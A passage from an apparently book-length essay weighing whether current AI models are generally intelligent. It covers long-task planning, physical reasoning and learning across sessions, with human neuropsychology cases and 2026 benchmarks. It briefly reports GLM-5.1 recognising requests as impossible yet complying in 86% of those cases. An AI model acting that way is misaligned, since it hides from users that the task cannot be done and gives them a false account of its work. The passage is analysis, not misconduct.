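Some people do well at short problems but badly at longer ones. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with injuries to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. The patients did well on intelligence tests but had great trouble organising their everyday lives. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands. They had to find out some facts, be at a certain place 15 minutes after they started, and buy a few things, such as a loaf of brown bread, while following rules such as not entering a shop except to buy something. No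 single errand was difficult, but the patients broke more rules and left more errands undone than healthy people did.

These patients are the closest human parallel to a model that excels at puzzles but can't reliably complete a week's work. They also complicate the test of whether other abilities depend on the missing one. Much of adult life depends on organising several tasks at once, yet few of us would say they had stopped being generally intelligent. They could understand the instructions, hold a conversation and reason well about a problem in front of them.

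Part of the answer may be that people can work around this kind of gap. In 2002 Tom Manly and colleagues found that people with brain injuries managed several tasks much better when a tone sounded from time to time as a cue to think about what they were doing. The tone gave no hint about what to do next, so the patients must still have been able to work that out. A harness that prompts a model to review its notes is a similar aid. But a person who reads the model's work every hour and corrects its plan is doing some of the planning, so success under those conditions is weaker evidence of the model's ability to plan.

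On short, well-defined problems, Astra no longer has a planning gap that could disqualify it. The remaining gap is unreliability in long and open-ended work. Two of the five tests count against the models, because a great deal depends on such work and most adults find simple errands easy. The evidence is less clear on whether the models know where they will fail, which is another of the tests. Astra checked its own predictions in the games, but in Mollick's trials Fable needed him to point out what was wrong. The other two tests favour the models, because Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games as it played and new models have quickly reduced the gap. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to at least 62.7% in about six months.

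The remaining gap is therefore better described as a difference in reliability than as a missing ability. It could still keep a system below the standard of a well-educated adult, because an employee who planned brilliantly for four hours but then needed someone to check that the work was still on course could not run the project alone.

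## Physical reasoning

A parent packing a car for a holiday has to plan what goes in first, judge whether the pram will fit behind the seats, and then lift it in.

"Physical reasoning" can mean any of three abilities. One is using words to answer questions about physical things, such as whether eggs would survive under a suitcase. Another is looking at a scene and predicting what will happen, such as that a glass is about to slide off a tray. The third is acting on objects with a body, such as by catching the glass. Most people have all three, so we rarely need to distinguish them in everyday life.

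The two sides of the dispute over AGI often mean different things by physical reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed generality only for tasks that people can pose and answer in words. That includes answering questions about physical situations, but excludes most of what is involved in learning from observation and acting in the world. LeCun has those other two abilities in mind when he argues that machines need to learn how the world behaves by watching it, and when he compares robots with an eight-year-old. People who mock chatbots for getting a question about a car wrong are criticizing their ability to answer in words, which is the ability defenders are most confident about.

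### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

He explained this by evolution, much as Goldfeder and colleagues explain why walking feels easier than chess. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills until they work without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and badly, and computers soon match them at it.

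The explanation is plausible, but the paradox doesn't always hold. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, for example, and computers now do it very well. People also tend to notice the examples that fit, because a task that is easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, seems unremarkable. Defenders of current AI can argue that evolution merely gave people a head start, since a toddler who stacks blocks relies partly on what Chollet calls priors. A critic can reply that if most of our evolution went into developing perception and movement, a system without them lacks most of what makes up intelligence.

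### Should you walk to the car wash?

A near-copy of Weeraman's question, with a car wash in place of his repair shop, spread on social media in February 2026. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Only five models said "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells tools for making AI answers more reliable, but it released the data from every run.

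Opper then had 10,000 people answer by choosing one of two buttons, and only 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but the guess that one person in a hundred would fail was still much too low. That guess put the gap between this failure and the Olympiad result at just over 100 IQ points. Opper's figure reduces the gap to about 80, not far above the 69 points a person could expect between their best and worst results across a thousand tests.

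A model can also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. It might say "drive" because driving seems the safer advice, rather than because it has noticed that the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing one fact. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so the answer should change to "walk". In 100 pairs of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 practically never missed a relevant requirement, but 18% of the time it applied one that wasn't relevant. Human raters made the first error about 4% of the time and the second 10% of the time, though their ratings had also helped to select the pairs, which makes their results look better. Nine of the ten models told the two versions apart less well than the raters did, and the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did slightly better than the raters.

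To study how seven freely available models arrived at their answers, Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Anyone who understands the question will say "drive" at every distance. The models' preference for driving grew with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, plus a roughly constant extra preference for driving. Six of them changed from "walk" to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The purpose of the trip therefore affected their answers, but so did the convenience of a short walk, when the purpose alone should have decided them.

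In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 similar trick questions, such as a request that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trick in 54.8% of them. That score is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that models got wrong. But when they asked again without the distracting details, the models usually got the relevant fact right, which suggests that they more often failed to use the knowledge than lacked it.

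Wu and colleagues report that a short added instruction closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues are more sceptical. Only one of their twelve planned comparisons of such instructions showed an improvement when a model had to get both versions of a question right. Some instructions may just make models more cautious. Neither group tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their results may not hold for the newest models.

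Some models can improve their answers to physics problems by experimenting. *PhysMent* (2026) gave language models a simulator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as it got more rounds. DeepSeek R1 relied more on what it already knew and averaged 48.5%.

### Possible and impossible events

Because a four-month-old baby can't say what a ball will do next, psychologists show the baby a possible event and an impossible one and measure how long it looks at each. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

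At Meta, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for AI in *IntPhys 2*. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. Each scene comes in four videos, so that the outcome possible in one setting is impossible in the other. A model therefore can't succeed just by recognising odd-looking movements. The benchmark has 1,416 videos, and guessing would score 50%.

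People scored 96.4% on the main videos and 92.4% on a harder set whose answers Meta has kept private. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% and 56.4%. It comes from a line of research that LeCun championed at Meta, in which a model predicts an abstract description of the missing parts of a video. Among the chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 55.6% and 56.1%.

The human scores are majority votes of three people, so they overstate how well one person does. If each person is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

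p² × (3 − 2p).

If people's errors are independent, a majority score of 92.4% corresponds to about 83% for one person, and 96.4% to about 89%. The individual figures are higher if people tend to misjudge the same videos. Either way, one person does far better than the models.

An earlier version of the benchmark used simpler scenes, and a V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on it. Meta's researchers made the new one harder with realistic settings, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. A later study, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), examined the internal features of a version of V-JEPA 2. Using those features, a simple classifier could identify which of four appearances a scene had with about 98% accuracy, but could tell possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy. This suggests that the low score wasn't just a result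 of how Meta posed the question.

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models newer than the chatbots in Meta's original comparison. They used 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Astra scored 53.6% overall, compared with 93.1% for people. On the physical and spatial questions alone, it also scored 53.6%, and people scored 94.9%. Reviewers had kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer, which eliminated about 85% of the candidate questions and must have raised the human score.

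Guo and colleagues also sorted the models' failures by cause, attributing 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to wrong inferences about what wasn't, and only 5% to faulty logic. This fits Moravec's observation well and resembles Banwait's finding in ARC-AGI-3 that Gemini played much better once it had a picture and a description of the game.

Models are also weak at inferring hidden physical properties from what they see. Physion++ shows pairs of scenes in which objects start from the same positions but behave differently because a property such as friction differs. A model that always gave the same prediction would get half the scenes right but none of the pairs. According to *PhysMind* (2026), GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in about 22% of pairs, slightly below the 23% expected from random guessing. This may be partly because models rely on general knowledge. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang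 and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 videos and texts, and the models relied more on remembered facts than on the material they were given. Such a model might estimate a car's length as 4.5 metres without measuring anything, because most cars are about that long.

### Robot arms and a Toyota

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each policy controlled a two-armed robot and had ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, such as inserting tubes. The best policy succeeded 12.8% of the time, while experts steering the same arms by remote control succeeded every time. In simulation, the best policy succeeded 8.8% of the time and the experts 76.0%.

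The people used the robots' arms instead of their own, so this comparison shows that the hardware is good enough and that the policies fail because they control it badly. But each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice with real robots, so matching them is a much higher standard than matching one ordinary adult.

Robot policies also aren't the systems that people are calling AGI. GPT-6 is one of those systems, and *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it by having it control simulated robotic hands without any training on the tasks. GPT-6 succeeded in 5.2% of its attempts at 50 tasks, while the best policy trained on the researchers' 18,000 human demonstrations succeeded in 29.1%.

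General models have done better at driving, though only at very low speed. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four models on driving a real Toyota Corolla along a 127-metre course between cones. The models chose the speed and steering from camera images, and the car kept moving while they computed their next command. Each had up to three attempts. Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Its average speed was under half a metre per second. The researchers estimate that a sixteen-year-old would need well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way at best, and the other two models did not get past the first corner.

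Astra probably wasn't specifically trained to drive, so learning the controls in two attempts is impressive. But it is weak evidence, because each model had only one series of attempts, and steering around cones at walking pace is a small part of what the 17-year-old in LeCun's example learns in 20 hours.

### The argument from Stephen Hawking

According to Johnson, Chen's group answers the objection that language models have no body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking. He communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence, so the group concludes that general intelligence can't require motor abilities.

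One reply is that Hawking first learned through his body. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease, and by then he had walked, climbed and steered a rowing boat. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought such experience was essential. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), he proposed that infants gradually learn through action that things continue to exist when out of sight.

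People whose disabilities began much earlier are a better test of this reply. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and many children with it never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found that children and adolescents with the disease did about as well as their healthy peers on intelligence tests. Smallpox blinded Nicholas Saunderson when he was about one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the post Hawking later held, and he lectured on optics.

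These people show that general intelligence doesn't require walking, sight or normal movement in childhood. But Saunderson could explore objects with his hands, and the children with muscular atrophy could watch other people handle them. No one has grown up without any way to sense or act on the world, so the human evidence can't show whether a mind could become generally intelligent without either.

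Hawking's example has another limitation that seems more important. His disease destroyed the nerve cells that drive the muscles, but he could still see that a cup was about to fall and ask someone to catch it, so he had lost the third ability but kept the second. The robots in RoboDojo have the reverse problem, with working arms but faulty control. His case is a good reason not to penalise an AI system for having no arms, but it doesn't excuse one that misjudges what it sees.

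### Does intelligence need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that intelligence depends on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as facts and rules. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related point about meaning by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. He thought that no symbols can mean anything unless some of them are connected to things in the world. The Indian Express raises the practical concern that the internet records comparatively little of what happens in the physical world.

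Harnad's example applies best to a system trained only on text. Today's leading models also take in images, and some take in video, which connects at least some of their words to things even though the models have no bodies. Some people have also learned a great deal with very little movement, which counts against requiring a body.

A more modest requirement is a world model, an internal representation of the world that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. This is closer to LeCun's position, and the disability cases don't count against it, because Hawking, Saunderson and the children with muscular atrophy all presumably had a world model. Someone who couldn't predict what would happen to a dropped glass, a closing door or a moving car would need constant supervision.

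Astra's predictions of moving patrols in ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can build at least a simple world model. It seems to lack an accurate model of ordinary physical scenes, but requiring a world model for general intelligence doesn't specify how accurate that model has to be. LeCun's approach to building world models also hasn't yet given a clear advantage on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 scored within two percentage points of the best chatbot.

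### Applying the five tests

The weakest evidence against the models is that they fail tasks people find easy. By that standard, people with face blindness would not count as generally intelligent either, because they struggle to recognize faces. The car-wash question is also harder for people than it looks.

The evidence on whether AI systems can learn physical tasks is mixed. Astra and Fable improved from one attempt at the cone course to the next, but even the best policy in HandsOn failed most of the time after extensive training on human demonstrations. The gap in physical reasoning is shrinking, at least for questions about scenes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.3% on the physical and spatial questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and Astra scored twice that.

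It is more useful here to ask whether the models act on information about their failures than whether they can predict them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 correctly explained what had gone wrong on the cone course but then drove no better. In Wu and colleagues' traps, GLM-5.1 often identified requests as impossible but went along with them anyway in 86% of those cases. A person who regularly did this would be hard to trust with unsupervised work, even if they could explain their mistakes well.

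The dependence test separates the three abilities most clearly. Very little intellectual work depends on having hands, and some proposed AGI scores leave motor skills out. Much more work depends on judging a scene correctly, including driving, nursing, cooking and most repairs. A person who can't see can use touch and hearing, but a model that misreads a video has no substitute unless somebody describes the scene for it. This gap matters relatively little if the definition of general intelligence is limited to work at a computer, but it is a serious weakness if the standard is the versatility of a well-educated adult, who is expected to notice when a glass is about to fall.

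## Learning from one session to the next

A well-educated adult who starts a new job is usually much better at it after six months. She has learned whom to ask, which forms the finance office sends back and which of her habits annoy people. An AI model that did the same job for six months would still have the same weights as on the first day. Critics see this as the clearest difference in kind between AI's gaps and human ones. Defenders reply that the software around a model can keep records for it, and that some people who can't form new memories are still intelligent.

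### What a model keeps

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that his daughter is allergic to peanuts. The harness adds the message to the context window, and the model applies its fixed weights to the whole conversation to produce a reply. The computer holds the intermediate results for every token in temporary memory to avoid recomputing them. For the rest of the session, the message can affect everything the model writes.

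After the session ends, the service clears the temporary memory. The company may keep a transcript and may use it to train a later model, but the current model can't access it on its own. On Tuesday the user opens a new session and asks for a birthday cake recipe. The weights are the same as on Monday, and the context window contains only his question, some standing instructions and whatever the harness adds. If the harness adds nothing about the allergy, the model may well suggest peanut butter icing.

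A benchmark called *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system stores outside them, e for its latest experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In ordinary use the weights do not change (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ), so anything the system learns has to go into s. Developers can work within this limit by using long context windows, written notes or retrieval from a store, or they can remove it by updating the weights.

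### Long context windows

The simplest remedy is never to end the session. If Monday's conversation continues on Tuesday, the allergy is still in the context window.

Models can learn a good deal this way. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Each AI system played each game five or ten times with its weights fixed. The researchers scored every attempt as a percentage of a reference score and measured learning by how much the average rose from the early attempts to the late ones. Claude Opus 5's average rose by 11.4 points when its context window held complete records of its previous attempts, but fell by 5.1 points when it had no record of them.

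The newest models did even better in a harness that kept the session going and let them run code. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8. College students who played the same games gained 10.4 on average, and the top scorers in each game gained 21.6. The models had an advantage because the students couldn't use code, but these results make it hard to argue that current models can't learn anything new.

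But a context window eventually fills up. Astra's 1.05 million tokens are roughly 790,000 English words, which a person could read in about 55 hours. That is enough for a long conversation but far less than a person takes in over a career, and video fills the window much faster. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

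Nor does a model necessarily make good use of what is in its window. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems series of related problems in six fields, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. Each system worked through them once with its earlier experience available and once starting afresh on every problem. The researchers then calculated

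gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points it could have gained. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, gained 25.4%. Even systems with the full history relied too heavily on recent problems and neglected relevant older ones.

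### Notes and retrieval

The harness can carry over short notes instead of the whole conversation. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can save notes automatically. A note such as "daughter allergic to peanuts" takes up almost no space and would prevent the mistake with the icing.

A model that keeps notes has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. It can also record a guess as a rule. In one of the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. Opus 5 had tried only one combination of the better gems, jade with opal, and it had failed. When the harness had the model revise its own instructions between attempts, it wrote that it should never combine gems of that quality, which ruled out a combination that would have worked. If the model had been able to see the original record, it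 could at least have noticed that it had tried only once.

Retrieval avoids some of this by storing many separate records and searching for the relevant ones when needed. The store can be very large, because the harness adds only a few records to the context window at a time. But the search can miss records that matter. If the father mentioned the allergy while discussing school lunches, a search for "birthday cake" may not find it. Retrieval also supplies records of practice, not the skill that practice produces. A pianist who had to read a diary of her lessons before every concert would know a lot about the piece but still play it badly.

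Asawa and colleagues compared several of these methods:

| What the system carried forward | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notes it wrote for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| The ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | – |
| A "playbook" revised after each problem | 8.6% | – |

The margins of error are several points wide, so retrieval and the full history are effectively tied for GPT-5.4. Neither notes nor retrieval clearly beat keeping the full history. Old notes could even do harm, because the tables' names and formats changed halfway through the database task, and some systems kept relying on outdated information despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

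The *Continual Learning Exam* tests something closer to a job, with 120 professional tasks of five assignments each. The assignments build on one another, and a system has to pass each one to reach the next. The systems' weights stayed fixed, but the harness could keep notes and other records. Even with feedback and a second try after each failure, the best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

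That result may not tell us much about learning, even though it sounds poor. Suppose a system passes 75% of the assignments it reaches and never improves. It will complete all five assignments in 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the tasks and pass about 46% of all the assignments, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. We can't tell from these two totals whether Opus 5 learned a lot and then met harder assignments, or learned nothing.

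### Updating the weights

The most direct way to make learning last is to keep training the model. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys much of what it had learned.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how learning a new fact can overwrite an old one. The network has learned that a + b should equal 10, and its weights are a = 5 and b = 5. We then train it on a second fact, that a alone should equal 9. Training changes a to 9 and leaves b at 5, because b has no effect on the new answer. The network now gets the second fact right, but its answer to the first is 14. Weights of 9 and 1 would have satisfied both facts, but training didn't find them because it corrected errors only on the second.

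Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Children who learn a new times table may get muddled for a while, but they don't usually forget the old one completely.

To preserve earlier skills, researchers can mix old examples with the new ones, limit how much the weights that matter most for those skills can change, or add new weights for new material. In the two-weight network, training on both facts together would lead to weights of 9 and 1. None of these methods is easy to apply to a model that millions of people use. One user's private facts shouldn't end up in weights that serve everyone else, and a company that has tested a model for safety would have to keep testing it as it changed.

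By late 2026, some experiments were encouraging. On 27 October, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method that alternates between "wake" and "sleep", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep it takes no input, transfers the information to previously unused weights, and then trains on examples it has generated by combining knowledge from different fields. When the model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, whereas ordinary training led to forgetting. People still set the method's schedule and rules.

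Inc. Russia reports that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether models could learn about new events. They invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian victory in the 2034 World Cup, so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. Their method, Synapse, uses a second model to write news articles and practice questions about the events, then trains the first model on them. With Synapse, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% with a leading alternative method. It was particularly good at questions that required connecting several events. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, looking up the answer in a database still worked better. The researchers haven't tested Synapse as a way of keeping up with real news over time.

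In a preprint of 16 November, researchers went further and had a model edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how the researchers, from six American universities, gave a model with 27 billion weights graded mathematics problems and the tools to change itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But lasting learning requires building on earlier gains, and every session started again from the original weights. Smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

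Commercial products are also appearing. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a service that automatically retrains freely available models on feedback from their users, but the article gives no measured results. The founders say that today's models are like brilliant graduates in their first job, but that employers value thirty years' experience.

### A score of zero

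*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten areas based on CHC theory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% in one of these areas, long-term memory storage, but in mathematics GPT-4 scored four points out of ten and GPT-5 scored all ten.

Testers give the system some information, let it have the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience, and then check what it remembers. It might have to reproduce a phone number or a limerick, put names to faces, or summarise a 3,000-word story. In other tests, the user asks for a comma before the "and" in every list, or teaches the system a cipher, and the system has to apply the preference or cipher later without a reminder. Testers must start a new session and turn off external tools such as internet search.

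These conditions practically guarantee a zero for a model on its own, because it retains nothing from the first session in the second. GPT-5's score was therefore predictable from how it works. A product with a memory feature might remember the phone number, and whether that should count depends on whether the feature is part of the system or an external tool.

Some of the tests are also harder than they sound. One requires recalling a list of 10 to 20 words after two days with at least 90% accuracy, and many well-educated adults would fail it. But hardly anyone would fail every test, since most people can give the gist of a story they read two days earlier.

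Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on long context windows a "contortion", their term for using a strong ability to make up for a missing one. A context window is like working memory, the small amount of information that people hold in mind while they think. Filling it with weeks of records makes a system seem to have long-term memory, but the method is inefficient, can overload the model's attention and breaks down when work lasts for days or weeks. The researchers make a similar criticism of retrieval, which they think hides the lack of a memory that develops with experience.

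People use such contortions too, and nobody minds if they work. Someone with a bad memory for names may write them down at meetings and manage well. The objection is strongest where the workaround fails. On the evidence so far, that happens in long tasks where there is too much to remember and it is hard to tell in advance what will matter. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an added module that keeps adjusting the model would be enough, so a solution need not alter the original weights.

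### H.M. and the three children

Hendrycks and colleagues say that models without long-term storage have "amnesia". Defenders of current AI can use this comparison to support their view, because people with severe amnesia can be plainly intelligent.

The most famous case is Henry Molaison, whom the scientific literature called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. Half an hour after lunch with Milner, he couldn't remember that he had eaten. Yet his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and he could hold a conversation and reason about a problem as long as he kept it in mind.

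H.M.'s condition closely resembles a language model's in some ways. What he had learned before 1953 corresponds to the weights, and whatever he was attending to corresponds to the context window. He could also work around his memory loss for a while. When Milner asked him to remember the number 584, he held on to it for 15 minutes by continually repeating an elaborate scheme for reconstructing it. Soon after his attention moved elsewhere, he had forgotten both the number and the request. The argument is that if H.M. was generally intelligent during those 15 minutes, so is a model that can reason and learn within a session but forgets afterwards.

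A critic can reply that H.M. could still learn. In 1962 Milner reported that H.M. had practised tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. Later studies found that he had also learned a few facts about people who became famous after his operation. His brain kept changing with experience, unlike a model's weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use.

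The three children Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described in 1997 support the critic even more strongly. All had damage to the hippocampus on both sides, one from birth, one from the age of four and one from the age of nine. They couldn't reliably say what they had done that day, and they got lost in familiar surroundings. But they went to mainstream schools, learned to speak, read and write competently, and acquired a roughly normal stock of facts. The child with damage from birth had no memories from before the injury to rely on, so she must have built up her knowledge of the world in some other way.

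These cases show that general intelligence doesn't require remembering the events of one's life. But all of these people were still capable of some lasting learning, so the cases don't show that general intelligence can exist without any.

H.M.'s deficit was milder than a model's across sessions but more severe within one. He lost his train of thought within moments of a distraction, whereas Astra can refer to a record of several days' conversation and use it to work out the rules of a new game. H.M. would probably have done badly at *Learn2Play Bench*.

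People with severe amnesia can be generally intelligent and still be unable to manage a job or a household. H.M. never lived independently. His parents and then a relative looked after him, and he spent his last 28 years in a care home. The parents of the three children said they couldn't leave them alone. If a model's memory is as bad as theirs, their example may justify calling it intelligent, but it also suggests that the model will need constant supervision.

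### Whether pretraining counts as a past

H.M. learned normally for 27 years before his operation. A defender can say that a model also did its learning in advance, during pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. In both cases, learning built up a large store of knowledge and then largely stopped.

As a child, H.M. largely decided what to look at, what to try and whom to ask, whereas engineers chose the model's data, its exercises and the method for adjusting its weights. The finished product doesn't include that method. Pretraining therefore proves that a company can train a model, while H.M.'s past proved that he himself could learn. The difference is real but smaller than it first appears, because H.M. didn't design how his brain stored information either, and his parents and teachers chose much of what he learned.

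It is also unclear why a system's past should matter. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him. The copy talks and behaves as he does but has never learned anything. Davidson thought it couldn't mean anything by its words, because it had no history of using them. Many others would say it could write his next philosophy paper and that this is good evidence of intelligence. On their view, pretraining needn't resemble a childhood, because only the resulting abilities count.

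Anyone who defines intelligence by learning should judge a system by how well it can learn now, not by what it learned in pretraining, which is part of what Chollet calls its priors. The comparison with earlier learning therefore explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but it does little to settle whether the lack of lasting learning disqualifies the model from being called generally intelligent.

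### Otto's notebook

If a harness saves notes for the model, has the system remembered something, or has it merely looked something up?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

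"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook, but not every piece of paper, as part of his mind because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without further checks. The paper adds, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

A notes file that the harness loads at the start of every session meets most of these conditions. It is always there, and the model can access it immediately and usually relies on it. If the model wrote the notes itself, the file also meets something like the last condition, leaving aside whether a model can consciously accept anything. An archive is a weaker case if the system searches it only occasionally. A file of instructions written by the user is weaker still, because it records what somebody else learned.

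In 2001, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued against Clark and Chalmers that human memory has patterns a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Defenders of AI can accept this, since they never claimed that a machine's memory has to be like a person's.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the memory belongs to the whole system of model, harness and file. The weights haven't changed, just as Otto's hippocampus hasn't recovered. Turning off the notes before a memory test would be like taking away Otto's notebook before asking him for directions. That would be unfair if the aim were to find out what he can do in daily life, but reasonable if a doctor wanted to know how his disease was progressing.

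Otto's notebook serves as a memory, but a limited one. He can write down an address but not how to ride a bicycle, and if the notebook were full of mistakes, it would mislead him. Evidence from Asawa and colleagues suggests that the notes models write for themselves are still unreliable in a similar way.

### Learning without engineers

Some researchers consider all of these substitutes irrelevant. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that autonomous learning is a "core capability". A toddler with a new toy may fiddle with it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what else the toy could do, and switches between these without anyone planning it. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once in use. Specialists collect the data, choose the training methods and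 rebuild the model when the world has changed, so the learning is "outsourced" to them.

They propose a system with one part that learns by watching, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. Demis Hassabis holds a related view. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that in February 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away and said that systems would need to be able to learn on their own.

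The claim that models learn essentially nothing is true of the weights but too strong for the systems that people use. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the better models chose actions to test their guesses about the rules and revised the guesses when the results contradicted them. They learned by acting, and no engineer planned this for them. Dupoux and colleagues make a stronger case about learning over months. New cases keep arising that the training data didn't cover, and a system that can respond only by adding to its notes will accumulate more and more notes without developing the practised skill that a person would.

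Their argument is also mainly about reliability. They call autonomous learning essential for AI systems that can operate dependably in the real world, and a key component of human intelligence. Neither claim quite implies that a system without such learning can't be generally intelligent. H.M., for example, had normal intelligence but couldn't operate dependably in the real world.

### How the five tests apply

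Failing at something that people find easy counts for as little here as elsewhere. Nearly everyone can remember yesterday's conversation, but H.M. couldn't.

The evidence is mixed on whether a system knows about its gap. H.M. was aware of his, and once told Milner that every day was "alone in itself". A model can also report that it has no record of earlier sessions, because its training data describes how such models work. As the database task showed, it has more trouble detecting that a particular note is out of date, and missing this causes mistakes.

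This gap has also lasted longer than the others, from GPT-4 to the leading models of late 2026. Better harnesses have reduced its practical effects, and the experiments at Google and elsewhere suggest that a model's weights don't have to stay fixed. As with the grid puzzles, though, the gap's persistence from one model to the next can't disqualify any single system.

Most of what makes an experienced employee more useful than a new one depends on lasting learning. Notes and retrieval can substitute for some of this learning, such as remembering facts, preferences and instructions, but they help much less with skills that come only with practice. No one has yet measured how far a system with good notes falls behind a person over six months in the same job.

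The learning test is the most serious for current AI because the missing ability is learning. A model without a harness can't learn anything that outlasts the session, which is worse than the condition of any of the amnesic patients. Anyone who defines general intelligence by the ability to learn, and expects learning to last, has good reason to say that such a model isn't generally intelligent. The case against the model and harness together is weaker because, with its records intact, the system can learn unfamiliar rules faster than the average student and use them again the next day. Its gap is in how much it can retain and how well it uses what it retains.

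## Turning an uneven profile into a verdict

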